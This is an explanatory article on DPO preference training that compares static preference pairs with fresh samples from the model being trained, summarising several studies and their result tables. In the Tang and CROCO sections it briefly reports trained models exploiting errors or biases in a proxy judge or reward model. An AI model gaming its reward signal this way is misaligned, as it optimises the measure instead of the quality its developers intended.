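# Fresh or fixed preference data in DPO: when sampling from the model being trained helps and when it hurts

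## How DPO works and where its training pairs come from

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that became famous with ChatGPT. Developers adopted DPO quickly, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

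Other models may have written the two responses in each pair long before training starts, or the model being trained may generate them during training. Experiments have given conflicting results about which source works better.

### From example answers to preferences

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a model that continues documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on prompts paired with good answers, raising the probability of each answer. Preference training usually starts from the resulting SFT model, which can follow instructions but has only been trained to imitate answers, without contrasting a plausible answer with a better one.

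A preference pair supplies that contrast with two responses to one prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The judge that makes the choice can be a person, a reward model (a network trained to score responses) or a general language model with grading instructions. Comparisons have a practical advantage over demonstrations because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer.

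To turn choices into something a training algorithm can use, DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the judge's choices depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

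### Deriving the loss

Preference training has two aims that pull against each other. The model should give responses with high reward, and it should not drift far from where it started, because the reward estimate is trustworthy only for familiar kinds of text and because a model that chases reward freely can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Writing $\pi$ for the model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, the goal for each prompt is

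$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures drift. It is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ over responses sampled from $\pi$, and the constant $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of it. Both terms are averages over the same samples, so they combine. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising

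$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution that takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ minimises the whole expression. When $\beta = 0.1$ and one response scores one point higher than another, the reward term multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

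Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a formula for the judge's choices in terms of the model's own probabilities. Put the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, ask for the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely, and the result is the DPO loss for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$:

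$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big], \qquad s(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The shift $s(y)$ is the change in a response's log-probability since training began. The margin $m$ measures how much larger this shift from the reference model is for the chosen response than for the rejected one. Training minimizes the average DPO loss over all the pairs, without fitting a separate reward model.

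### One pair, step by step

The gradient of the loss gives the direction of each update:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta s(y_c) - \nabla_\theta s(y_r)\big]$$

The bracketed term pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$, a weight between 0 and 1, scales this push. It is large for pairs the model still orders wrongly and small for pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate when they left this weight out.

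In an invented example, $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model assigns a log-probability of −120 to the chosen response and −110 to the rejected one.

| Moment | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −120 | −110 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Later, chosen up and rejected down | −115 | −125 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| Later, both down | −130 | −140 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
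| Later, pair moved the wrong way | −125 | −95 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.88 |

At the start, the model and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of $\log 2 = 0.693$ and a weight of one half. This includes the pair here, even though its rejected response is more probable than its chosen one. In the second row, the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 5 and the rejected one's has fallen by 15. The margin is now $0.1 \times (5 + 15) = 2$, so the pair has little further effect on the model.

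In the third row, both responses have become less probable, yet the loss is exactly as low because it depends only on the difference. Lambert reports that this often happens in real training. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which no judge compared, and he gives this as one possible reason why methods that sample from the model can beat plain DPO.

### Who writes the responses

The DPO loss uses the probability of each response under two models, the one being trained and a fixed reference model. These probabilities can be computed for any text, so the pair can come from any source. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues outlined, the reference model writes both responses and people label them, but they added that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets. When the model that produced a dataset was unavailable, they first fine-tuned their own starting model on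 the chosen responses to make it more like that model.

Reusing existing preference data became the norm. Static data, also called off-policy or offline data, are preference pairs fixed before training, usually with responses written by other models. On-policy data, or fresh samples, are pairs whose responses came from a current or recent checkpoint (saved state) of the model being trained. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model.

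Between a downloaded dataset and constant sampling lies a range of arrangements. The SFT model can answer every prompt once before training begins, with all of training running on that single batch. In iterative DPO, training proceeds in rounds, and the latest checkpoint writes a new batch for each round. Online DPO goes furthest and samples at every step. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, set out the procedure as a short loop:

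1. Draw a prompt.
2. Sample two responses from the model as it now stands.
3. Have a larger language model pick the better one.
4. Make one DPO update on that pair and return to the first step.

They showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the scores, because language models tend to favour an answer for its position.

Guo and colleagues wanted to remove two mismatches between a static dataset and the model's own responses. The first exists when training starts, and the second develops as the model changes. Sampling a single batch from the SFT model removes only the first. In their summarisation test, human raters preferred the online version's output in 64% of comparisons and the offline version's in 8%, and the rest were ties. However, the offline version learned from human labels collected earlier, while the online version learned from the choices of a large language model.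 Because the judge changed along with the source of the responses, the result cannot be attributed to fresh sampling alone.

Researchers define "on-policy" differently, which makes their results harder to compare. In *SimpleMix*, Li and Khashabi (2025) count responses from the SFT model as on-policy, and note that this differs from usage in much of the reinforcement learning literature. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) reserve the term for samples from the current model. Lambert describes a looser usage, in which a dataset is on-policy "in a sense" if the model being trained generated some of the responses in a larger pool.

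A fresh response has no preference label. Paying people to judge new responses at every training step would cost far too much, so researchers use a reward model or a language model instead. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the automatic judge for the online runs was trained on the same human comparisons that the offline runs used directly, so fresh sampling added new responses but no new human judgments. Guo and colleagues pointed out that a reward model trained on other models' answers may also grade the new model's answers less reliably.

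### UltraFeedback, PairRM and AlpacaEval 2.0

Studies comparing static and fresh data often use UltraFeedback as the static dataset. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built it by gathering 63,967 prompts and having four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. It deliberately included weaker and stronger versions of the same model family, so that writing style alone would not reveal whether an answer was good or bad. GPT-4 then scored all four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

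PairRM is a small model, with 0.4 billion parameters, that scores two responses against each other. According to LLM-Blender's *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*, it matched human preferences 59% of the time on a set of chatbot conversations, compared with 64% for GPT-4 and 34% for random guessing. It takes in at most 412 tokens of each response, a tight limit given that UltraFeedback's answers average 305. UltraFeedback was also one of its six training datasets, so its scores may well be more reliable on those answers than on a new model's. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, discarded UltraFeedback's original labels and relabelled its pairs with PairRM so that the same model would judge both static and fresh pairs.

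Many studies evaluate the final model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction, and GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. The judge is biased toward long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's own win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed.

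The length-controlled win rate corrects for differences in answer length. It uses a regression that predicts the judge's preferences from which model answered, how the two answers differ in length, and how hard the instruction is for the baseline. Setting the length difference to zero then gives the corrected win rate. With this correction, the range of the baseline's win rates shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where human visitors vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

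That correlation is impressive, but it describes the ranking of 38 quite different models, so a gap of one or two points between two versions of the same model may not mean anything. If each comparison were a plain win or loss, the standard error on a win rate of 25% over 805 instructions would be about 1.5 points. The instructions are fairly simple and all in English, so a high score is weak evidence of ability in hard reasoning or other languages. Dubois and colleagues also did not correct the judge's other biases, such as favoring lists and its own output. Because GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's original labels, a model trained on those labels may be learning the preferences of a model closely related to the judge.

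### The price of fresh samples

A static dataset only has to be downloaded. Its users can also compute the reference model's probabilities once and store them, which Lambert estimates halves the peak memory needed for training. With fresh samples, the model has to generate text, which is slow, and a judge has to read all of it. At the batch size of 128 that Guo and colleagues used, a run of 12,000 steps needs about three million responses and, with each pair judged in both orders, about three million judgements. UltraFeedback contains 255,864 responses in total, which its makers had to produce only once.

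Developers have not settled on where preference pairs should come from. Lambert recounts that the work around Tülu 3, an open model released in November 2024, supported mixing in answers from the model being trained. A year later, the recipes for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took every chosen response from one outside model, Qwen 3 32B, and every rejected response from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Their developers expected the contrast within a pair to matter more than which model produced it. Sun and colleagues observe that some developers who use fresh samples start with them, while others train on static pairs first, without clear guidelines for either choice.

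The choice between fresh and static data depends on more than budget, because fresh samples don't always work better. Sun and colleagues found that fresh samples gave about three times the gain of static data for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times the gain for Zephyr. A team with a model like Zephyr could pay for millions of samples and end up with a worse model than the free dataset would have given it.

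## Controlled experiments in which fresh samples win

Most controlled comparisons published before Sun and colleagues' Zephyr result had favoured fresh samples. Two 2024 studies did much to establish that view, and later papers still cite them for it. Both used models that were small for the time, but they are valuable because they carefully isolated the source of the responses, whereas Guo and colleagues had changed the source and the judge together.

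It was not obvious that fresh samples would win. A program learning to play a game gets a true score for each attempt, so practice brings in new information. Tang and colleagues wanted to know why sampling should help at all when it adds no new human judgments.

### Two routes from one dataset

They began with four public collections of human comparisons, covering summaries, helpful answers, harmless answers and side-by-side chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena. For each task they trained a "golden" judge with 11 billion parameters, which stood in for human raters and relabelled every pair. Two routes led on from the relabelled pairs:

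- **Offline:** train a model with 770 million parameters directly on the pairs.
- **Online:** first train a proxy judge, also with 770 million parameters, on the pairs. Then let the model write new responses and have the proxy judge label them.

The golden judge graded each trained model by comparing its answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline. The baseline had an advantage over all the other models because it had trained online with the golden judge itself. This setup is artificial, but it gave the researchers a known standard of quality, which the online runs could access only through an imperfect copy of the judge.

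Both routes used a close relative of DPO called IPO. With the margin $m$ defined as in DPO, the IPO loss is

$$ \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(m-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, while IPO's loss is lowest at a margin of one half and rises beyond it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is one half when the chosen response's log-probability has gained 5 more than the rejected one's. Tang and colleagues expected their findings to carry over to DPO because earlier work had found that the two losses behave similarly.

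A model can score higher just because training moved it further from its starting point, so each model's win rate was plotted against its KL divergence from the SFT model. On all four tasks, the win rate first rose with the divergence and then fell as the models began to exploit errors in the proxy judge or overfit the fixed pairs. At the same divergence, the online models generally did better, and their best win rates were higher on every task. The gap was wide for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two tasks.

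Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the online runs' advantage, because the researchers tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths offline but only one setting online. However, they did not equalise compute, and the online runs used more.

### The same samples in a different order

One possible reason for the gap is variety. An online run keeps producing new responses from a model that keeps changing, so its data may cover more of the possible answers than a static dataset does. Tang and colleagues tested this by turning online data into static data:

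1. They ran online training and saved every batch of 32 labelled pairs in order. A standard run of 4,000 steps yields 128,000 pairs.
2. They went back to the SFT model and trained it on the saved batches in the original order, without sampling anything. The same start and the same data should give the same updates, and the replay did closely match the online run.
3. They shuffled the saved data and trained from the SFT model once more.

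The shuffled dataset contained every prompt, response and label that the online run had used, so it was just as varied. But training on it worked little better than training on the original static pairs, so variety could not explain the advantage of fresh samples in most of these runs.

Shuffling removes the match between each pair and the model being updated. At step 100 of the online run, the model is likely to give either response in the pair, so raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other directly changes what it writes. After shuffling, the update at step 100 may use two responses from step 3,900 that the model would almost never produce at that stage. Near the end of training, an update may use responses from early in the run and correct tendencies the model no longer has.

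Slightly stale samples did no harm. As the researchers gradually increased the amount of shuffling, performance held steady for a while before it dropped. This tolerance matters for the cost of training, and later experiments have measured how long developers can wait before refreshing the samples.

On the Chatbot Arena task, however, shuffled data came close to matching the online run. As model size increased from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the penalty for shuffling shrank on two of the three tasks tested. The gap between online training and the original static pairs also shrank, but more slowly. Order may therefore matter less for large models than the main result suggests, and even an 11-billion-parameter model is small by current standards.

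### Strong answers that taught the model little

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the static responses were not good enough. They took the models that had finished online training, which had very high win rates, and had them generate two new responses to each prompt. The golden judge labelled these pairs, so the labels were better than those used in the online runs. They then trained the SFT model offline on these pairs for up to 20,000 steps. Its win rate rose slightly and then stayed low, far below that of the models that had generated its training data.

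Standard theory predicts that the best solution to the offline IPO problem would improve on the model that generated the data, if the data could contain any possible response. Tang and colleagues suspect that this assumption fails in practice because a highly trained model produces only a narrow range of responses.

They went on to vary who wrote each side of the pair, using the SFT model and two checkpoints from the online run:

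| The two responses in each pair | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Both from step 4,000 | Slight improvement on the SFT model |
| One from step 800, one from step 4,000 | No clear benefit from the larger contrast |
| One from the SFT model, one from step 800 | Markedly better |
| Original static pairs | Also good, with the better of the two depending on the task |

Pairs helped when at least one response came from the SFT model. This is likely because such a pair includes something the model currently does, often as the rejected response, which training can then correct. When both responses are polished and unlike what the model writes, it can learn to rank them without ever writing anything like either.

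Tang and colleagues trained their SFT model on both responses from every pair in the four collections, so their static pairs resembled the model's own samples from the beginning, unlike those in a dataset such as UltraFeedback. The last row of the table therefore doesn't support static data in general.

### Ranking pairs and writing answers

DPO and IPO turn a language model into a classifier of preference pairs. A positive margin means the model has ranked the pair correctly. The proxy judges had training accuracies of about 70% to 90%, while the offline models peaked at around 70%, so offline training might catch up once its models classify more accurately.

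The results did not support this. Among the offline runs, accuracy on the static pairs had almost no relation to the quality of the answers. The online models classified those pairs correctly only about half the time or less, yet still wrote better answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) states more generally that DPO has no theoretical guarantee linking a lower loss to a higher expected reward.

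The probabilities show how a model can get better at ranking responses without getting better at writing them. In every run, the preferred responses in the static dataset became less probable, most steeply in offline training. An offline model can still rank a pair correctly if the rejected response's probability falls further. An online model trains on responses it is currently likely to give, so its updates shift probability towards the better ones. Those responses keep changing, which may be why it never becomes good at classifying any fixed set. None of the models, online or offline, could rank pairs of its own samples better than chance.

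Tang and colleagues also tested a Best-of-2 loss, which applies ordinary supervised fine-tuning to the better response in each pair and ignores the rejected one. Online training still did better on most tasks, but on Chatbot Arena offline training did about as well, and slightly better at large divergences. With this loss, training on shuffled online data worked about as well as the online run. The damage from shuffling therefore seems to depend on lowering the probability of rejected responses, which both DPO and IPO do.

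Later work that used DPO itself confirmed the main gap between online and offline training. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) compared online and offline DPO from the same SFT model, with the same hyperparameters and number of updates, and found that online DPO performed better. A second pass over the static pairs did not close the gap. Online DPO also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, using a reward model trained on the same comparisons and no further human labels.

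### Where the reward peaks

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) concluded that whether fresh sampling matters depends on whether the reference model already tends to give the best responses.

Their simplest test is a bandit problem, in which a model makes one choice and receives one reward. The vocabulary has 100 tokens, numbered 0 to 99. A response consists of ten tokens, and its reward is the average of their scores. The reference model favours tokens around number 15. The researchers used two ways of scoring a token $a$:

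$$R_1(a) = e^{-\left(\frac{a-70}{10}\right)^2}, \qquad R_2(a) = e^{-\left(\frac{a-20}{10}\right)^2}$$

Under $R_2$ the best token is number 20, which the reference model already uses often. Under $R_1$ it is number 70, which is about eight times rarer. Because the ten tokens in a response are drawn independently, the ideal response under $R_1$ is roughly a billion times less likely than the ideal response under $R_2$.

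A static sample from the reference model contains almost nothing close to the best response under $R_1$. Training on it can teach the model to favour the few responses with some tokens in the sixties, but little beyond that. If the model then writes a new batch, tokens in the sixties turn up more often and some responses go further. Each batch gives the next one a better starting point. Under $R_2$, the first batch already contains responses near the peak, so there is little room to improve.

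Tajwar and colleagues held the total amount of data fixed and trained on the best of every ten sampled responses. Small batches from recent versions of the model worked better than large batches that became outdated as the model trained. Using older samples hurt performance much more under $R_1$ than under $R_2$.

They then built three tasks for language models in which the reward depends only on length:

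- **Min Length** rewards short responses, and the ideal is no text at all. The reference model rarely comes close to that.
- **Mode Length** rewards responses close to 203 tokens, the average in the dataset, so the model is already near the target.
- **Skew Length** also rewards short responses, but the researchers cut 95% of the responses in the preference data to random, mostly short lengths. The data no longer resemble what the reference model writes.

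The experiments on sample freshness used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each update used 64 responses, and the model generated between 64 and 256 responses at a time. At 64, every update used samples from the current model, while at 256 the fourth update used samples from a model three updates old. Fresher samples gave faster progress and shorter responses on Min Length, and the differences were larger on Skew Length. Freshness made almost no difference on Mode Length. The benefit also appeared with a 1.4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences, under two other training algorithms.

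Reusing a sample is different from letting it age. PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, probably because it limits the influence of samples that no longer fit the current model. Training on the best of several responses has no such limit, and a second update on each sample helped but many more did harm.

### On-policy and offline DPO compared

Those tests varied the age of samples within methods that always sample from the model being trained. Tajwar and colleagues also compared static and fresh data directly, using DPO for the length tasks and IPO for the bandit problem. In the on-policy version, the model wrote several responses to a prompt, a reward model ranked them, and training used pairs of higher- and lower-ranked responses.

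| Task | Offline result | Offline time | On-policy result | On-policy time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with $R_1$ (reward, higher is better) | 0.82 | 1.7 hours | 0.92 | 0.12 hours |
| Min Length (tokens, lower is better) | 1.0 | 1.3 hours | 1.0 | 0.4 hours |
| Skew Length (tokens, lower is better) | 11.8 | 0.12 hours | 0.0 | 0.4 hours |

On Min Length, both versions reached the same solution, but fresh sampling reached it sooner. On Skew Length, the offline version stopped improving early. Its average of 11.8 tokens has a reported uncertainty of 14.0, so its runs probably differed a great deal. On Mode Length, all the methods performed about equally well, as the bandit results would suggest.

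The time savings will not carry over to most practical training. Longer responses take longer to generate, and in these two length tasks a successful model generates almost no text. Sampling from a chatbot becomes slower as it learns to give fuller answers.

For a theoretical account, Tajwar and colleagues turned to the KL divergence, which changes when its two arguments swap places. Training on a model's own samples minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, where $p$ is the model and $q$ the ideal distribution. Supervised fine-tuning on good static answers minimises a version of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. For a simple model with one adjustable number per answer, a single step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-probability of answer $y$ by the following amounts, apart from a constant shared by all answers:

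$$\text{own samples: } \eta\, p(y)\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right] \qquad \text{static answers: } \eta\,\big[q(y)-p(y)\big]$$

Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 40% each, and the ideal values are 50% and 1%. One training step on the model's own samples moves their log-probabilities apart by $0.4\,\eta\log 50$, or about $1.56\eta$, while one step of supervised fine-tuning moves them apart by only $0.49\eta$. Training on its own samples lets the model shift quickly toward the better of two answers it already gives, which is called mode-seeking.

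The factor $p(y)$ can also work against fresh samples. If both answers start at 1% and the targets stay the same, the step on the model's own samples separates them by only $0.04\eta$, while supervised fine-tuning separates them by $0.49\eta$. A model that rarely samples a good answer has few chances to learn from it. Fresh sampling succeeded in the bandit and length tasks because partial progress earned partial reward. Token 60 scores higher than token 50, and a response of 50 tokens scores higher than one of 100. If only the complete answer earns reward, the model has no partial rewards to guide it there.

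This analysis does not settle whether on-policy or offline DPO is better. The researchers argue that offline DPO is also mode-seeking, since it pushes rejected responses down. They see sampling and the contrast within each pair as complementary, because sampling supplies relevant responses and the contrast provides a strong signal about them.

### Another model's answers in seven languages

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used EuroLLM-9B, an open model for European languages, to generate 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts in seven languages. A reward model scored all the responses. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the response closest to two standard deviations below the average score became the rejected one. EuroLLM-9B generated all the responses before training began, so the data is on-policy in the looser sense that it came from the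 starting model in a single batch.

The researchers then repeated the procedure, training EuroLLM-9B on responses from aya-3B, a model with a third as many parameters. They trained once on each language separately and once on all seven together, and measured the effect on 32 datasets that test reading comprehension, knowledge and reasoning. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of the 14 cases when trained on its own responses, by up to 3.6 points. Training on aya-3B's responses raised its score by at most 1.7 points, and in many cases the score barely changed or fell slightly.

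The gains average about 0.55 points over the 14 cases with the model's own responses and 0.14 points with aya-3B's. A single gain of 3.6 points, in Italian, accounts for almost half of the 0.55-point average. In Danish, aya-3B's responses did better, with gains of 1.7 points under both forms of training, compared with 1.0 and 1.1 for the model's own.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the data's origin, not its quality, causes the difference. Their experiment cannot separate the two, because the only outside source they tried was aya-3B, a weaker model whose responses also received lower reward scores. They also sampled from aya-3B at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM-9B. A lower temperature makes sampling less random, so aya-3B's 64 responses to a prompt were probably more alike and made less informative pairs.

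In a small test on Danish, EuroLLM-9B gained about 0.6 points from training on pairs it had written in advance, while online DPO, which samples continuously, stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. The online version drew 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, and Zhang and colleagues call the result suggestive. They suspect that the model learned to exploit the reward model's biases. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) raises a similar concern about online DPO with a weak judge that is not updated.

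### Static data much better than the model's own

None of these experiments fully tests the case where static data should help most, which is when much more capable models wrote the responses. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the outside responses came from a weaker model, and most of Tang and colleagues' static pairs resembled the SFT model's output.

Tang and colleagues came closest to testing this with pairs from their fully trained online models. Those responses were far better than the SFT model's, but they didn't help. However, they came from a single model of the same size, trained for 4,000 steps against one proxy judge. A dataset with answers from many strong models contains a wider range of content and styles, including knowledge that the smaller model may lack, so this result is weak evidence about such a dataset.

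Skew Length also had static responses better than the model's own, at least by that task's measure, since most were much shorter, but fresh samples still won. Brevity is an unusual skill, however, because any model can shorten a response by stopping sooner, but it can't so easily produce a correct explanation of an unfamiliar subject, even with many samples.

Some later studies included responses from stronger models. In safety training experiments, *More is Less* (2025) compares a model's own responses with pairs containing answers from GPT-4o and several larger open models. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that the quality of the chosen response matters most and that on-policy data may not always be essential.

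In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues used DPO to train Mistral-7B on pairs that included answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The chosen responses became more probable and the rejected ones less so, whereas both had become less probable with their 1.4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm. They attributed the difference to the larger model and to the clearer contrast between answers from models of unequal ability. The GPT-written pairs would have suited a comparison with fresh samples, but they used them only to compare offline methods with one another and never trained Mistral-7B on its own samples to see which worked better.

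## Two-round experiments on five models, with opposite results

The 2024 studies left open what happens when the static pairs come from many models, some much stronger than the model being trained. In *Diversity First, Quality Later*, Sun, Li and Hu (2025) compared such pairs with fresh ones on five open models. They published the paper in August and, with two more authors, presented a revised version at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

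Zephyr did better with static pairs at first, but after one round of training on them, it gained more from its own samples. This change within one model is harder to attribute to other causes than the difference between Zephyr and Llama-3.

### Two rounds, four orders

Sun and colleagues trained each model for two rounds, using either static or on-policy pairs in each round. The four resulting sequences let them compare the two sources from three starting points: the original model, the model after a static round, and the model after an on-policy round.

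The static pairs consisted of UltraFeedback's responses. For an on-policy round, the checkpoint from the start of that round generated two responses to each of the same prompts at a temperature of 0.7. PairRM labelled both kinds of pair, so the two sources differed only in the responses.

All the sampling for a round happened before any of its training. Each update used 128 pairs, so if each UltraFeedback prompt supplied one pair, a round lasted about 500 updates. By the end of the round, the model was training on responses it had written about 500 updates earlier.

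At the start of each round, the researchers made the latest checkpoint the new reference model. This resets every margin to zero, so every pair gets a weight of one half again, including pairs the model had already learned.

They also set $\beta$ to 0.01, a tenth of the value in the earlier worked example. The shift that cut a pair's weight to 0.12 in that example would only cut it to 0.45 here. A pair therefore keeps influencing training long after the model starts to order it correctly, and the model can move far from where it started.

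### Llama-3, Zephyr and Phi-2

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chat model Meta released in April 2024, had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The Zephyr checkpoint was a version of Mistral-7B with supervised fine-tuning only. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, had no earlier preference training either.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent, with the change since the previous round in brackets.

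| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Static | None | 27.73 (+3.14) | 20.77 (+12.65) | 5.97 (+0.16) |
| On-policy | None | 34.04 (+9.45) | 13.70 (+5.58) | 4.21 (−1.60) |
| Static | Static | 27.83 (+0.10) | 23.77 (+3.00) | 6.44 (+0.47) |
| Static | On-policy | 40.57 (+12.84) | 33.28 (+12.51) | 4.92 (−1.05) |
| On-policy | Static | 36.36 (+2.32) | 22.22 (+8.52) | 5.73 (+1.52) |
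| On-policy | On-policy | 44.52 (+10.48) | 19.16 (+5.46) | 5.55 (+1.34) |

The headline ratios come from the first round alone. Llama-3 gained 9.45 points from its own samples and 3.14 from static pairs, a ratio of about 3. Zephyr gained 5.58 points from its own samples and 12.65 from static pairs, a ratio of 0.44, which Sun and colleagues round down to 0.4 in their abstract.

The results table in the original paper uses the inverse ratio, the static gain divided by the on-policy gain, so Llama-3's first round appears as 0.33 and Zephyr's as 2.27. The paper's text about Zephyr has the inequality signs the wrong way round, so a ratio above one seems to favour on-policy data. The win rates clearly show that static data did better for Zephyr.

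For Llama-3, on-policy pairs gave much better results than static pairs from all three starting points. One on-policy round improved the model more than two static rounds, the second of which added only a tenth of a point.

Phi-2 instead did better with static pairs each time, but it learned little from either source. Three of the four orders left it slightly below its starting score. The best order, static pairs in both rounds, raised it by 0.63 points.

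### Order matters most for Zephyr

Zephyr's final score was 33.28 when it trained on static pairs and then on-policy pairs, and 22.22 when the order was reversed. Two on-policy rounds produced the lowest final score of the four sequences, 19.16, even though they required twice as many fresh responses as the best order.

Which data helped Zephyr more in the second round depended on the first. The original Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own samples as from static pairs. After a static round, it gained four times as much from its own samples, 12.51 points against 3.00. After an on-policy round, it still gained more from static pairs, 8.52 points against 5.46. Within two rounds, then, Zephyr's own samples became the better source only after training on static pairs, not simply after more training. This led Sun and colleagues to propose that alignment has two stages.

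Llama-3 also did better with static pairs first when it had one round of static pairs and one of fresh pairs, scoring 40.57 against 36.36 for the reverse order. But it scored highest with no static pairs at all, so starting with a static round seems to take less compute but lower the final score by about four points.

Zephyr improved slowly but steadily on its own samples, gaining 5.58 points in the first round and 5.46 in the second. It might have caught up after four or five on-policy rounds, in which case static pairs would make Zephyr's progress faster but wouldn't be necessary. Sun and colleagues stopped at two rounds, so their results can't show whether it would have.

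### Qwen2.5 and Pythia

Sun and colleagues also ran the same four orders on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and Pythia-6.9B, which the nonprofit EleutherAI built for research. They first fine-tuned both models with supervised learning for one epoch on UltraChat, a large set of synthetic conversations.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.41 | 1.81 |
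| Static | None | 7.24 (+1.83) | 1.28 (−0.53) |
| On-policy | None | 4.85 (−0.56) | 1.02 (−0.79) |
| Static | Static | 9.27 (+2.03) | 2.51 (+1.23) |
| Static | On-policy | 7.65 (+0.41) | 2.01 (+0.73) |
| On-policy | Static | 7.08 (+2.23) | 2.79 (+1.77) |
| On-policy | On-policy | 5.75 (+0.90) | 2.21 (+1.19) |

Static pairs gave better results than on-policy pairs in all six comparisons. The Qwen2.5 result is more convincing, because two static rounds raised its score from 5.41 to 9.27, while two on-policy rounds barely changed it. Pythia got worse in the first round with both kinds of pairs, and its scores stayed so low that it beat the baseline on only a few instructions.

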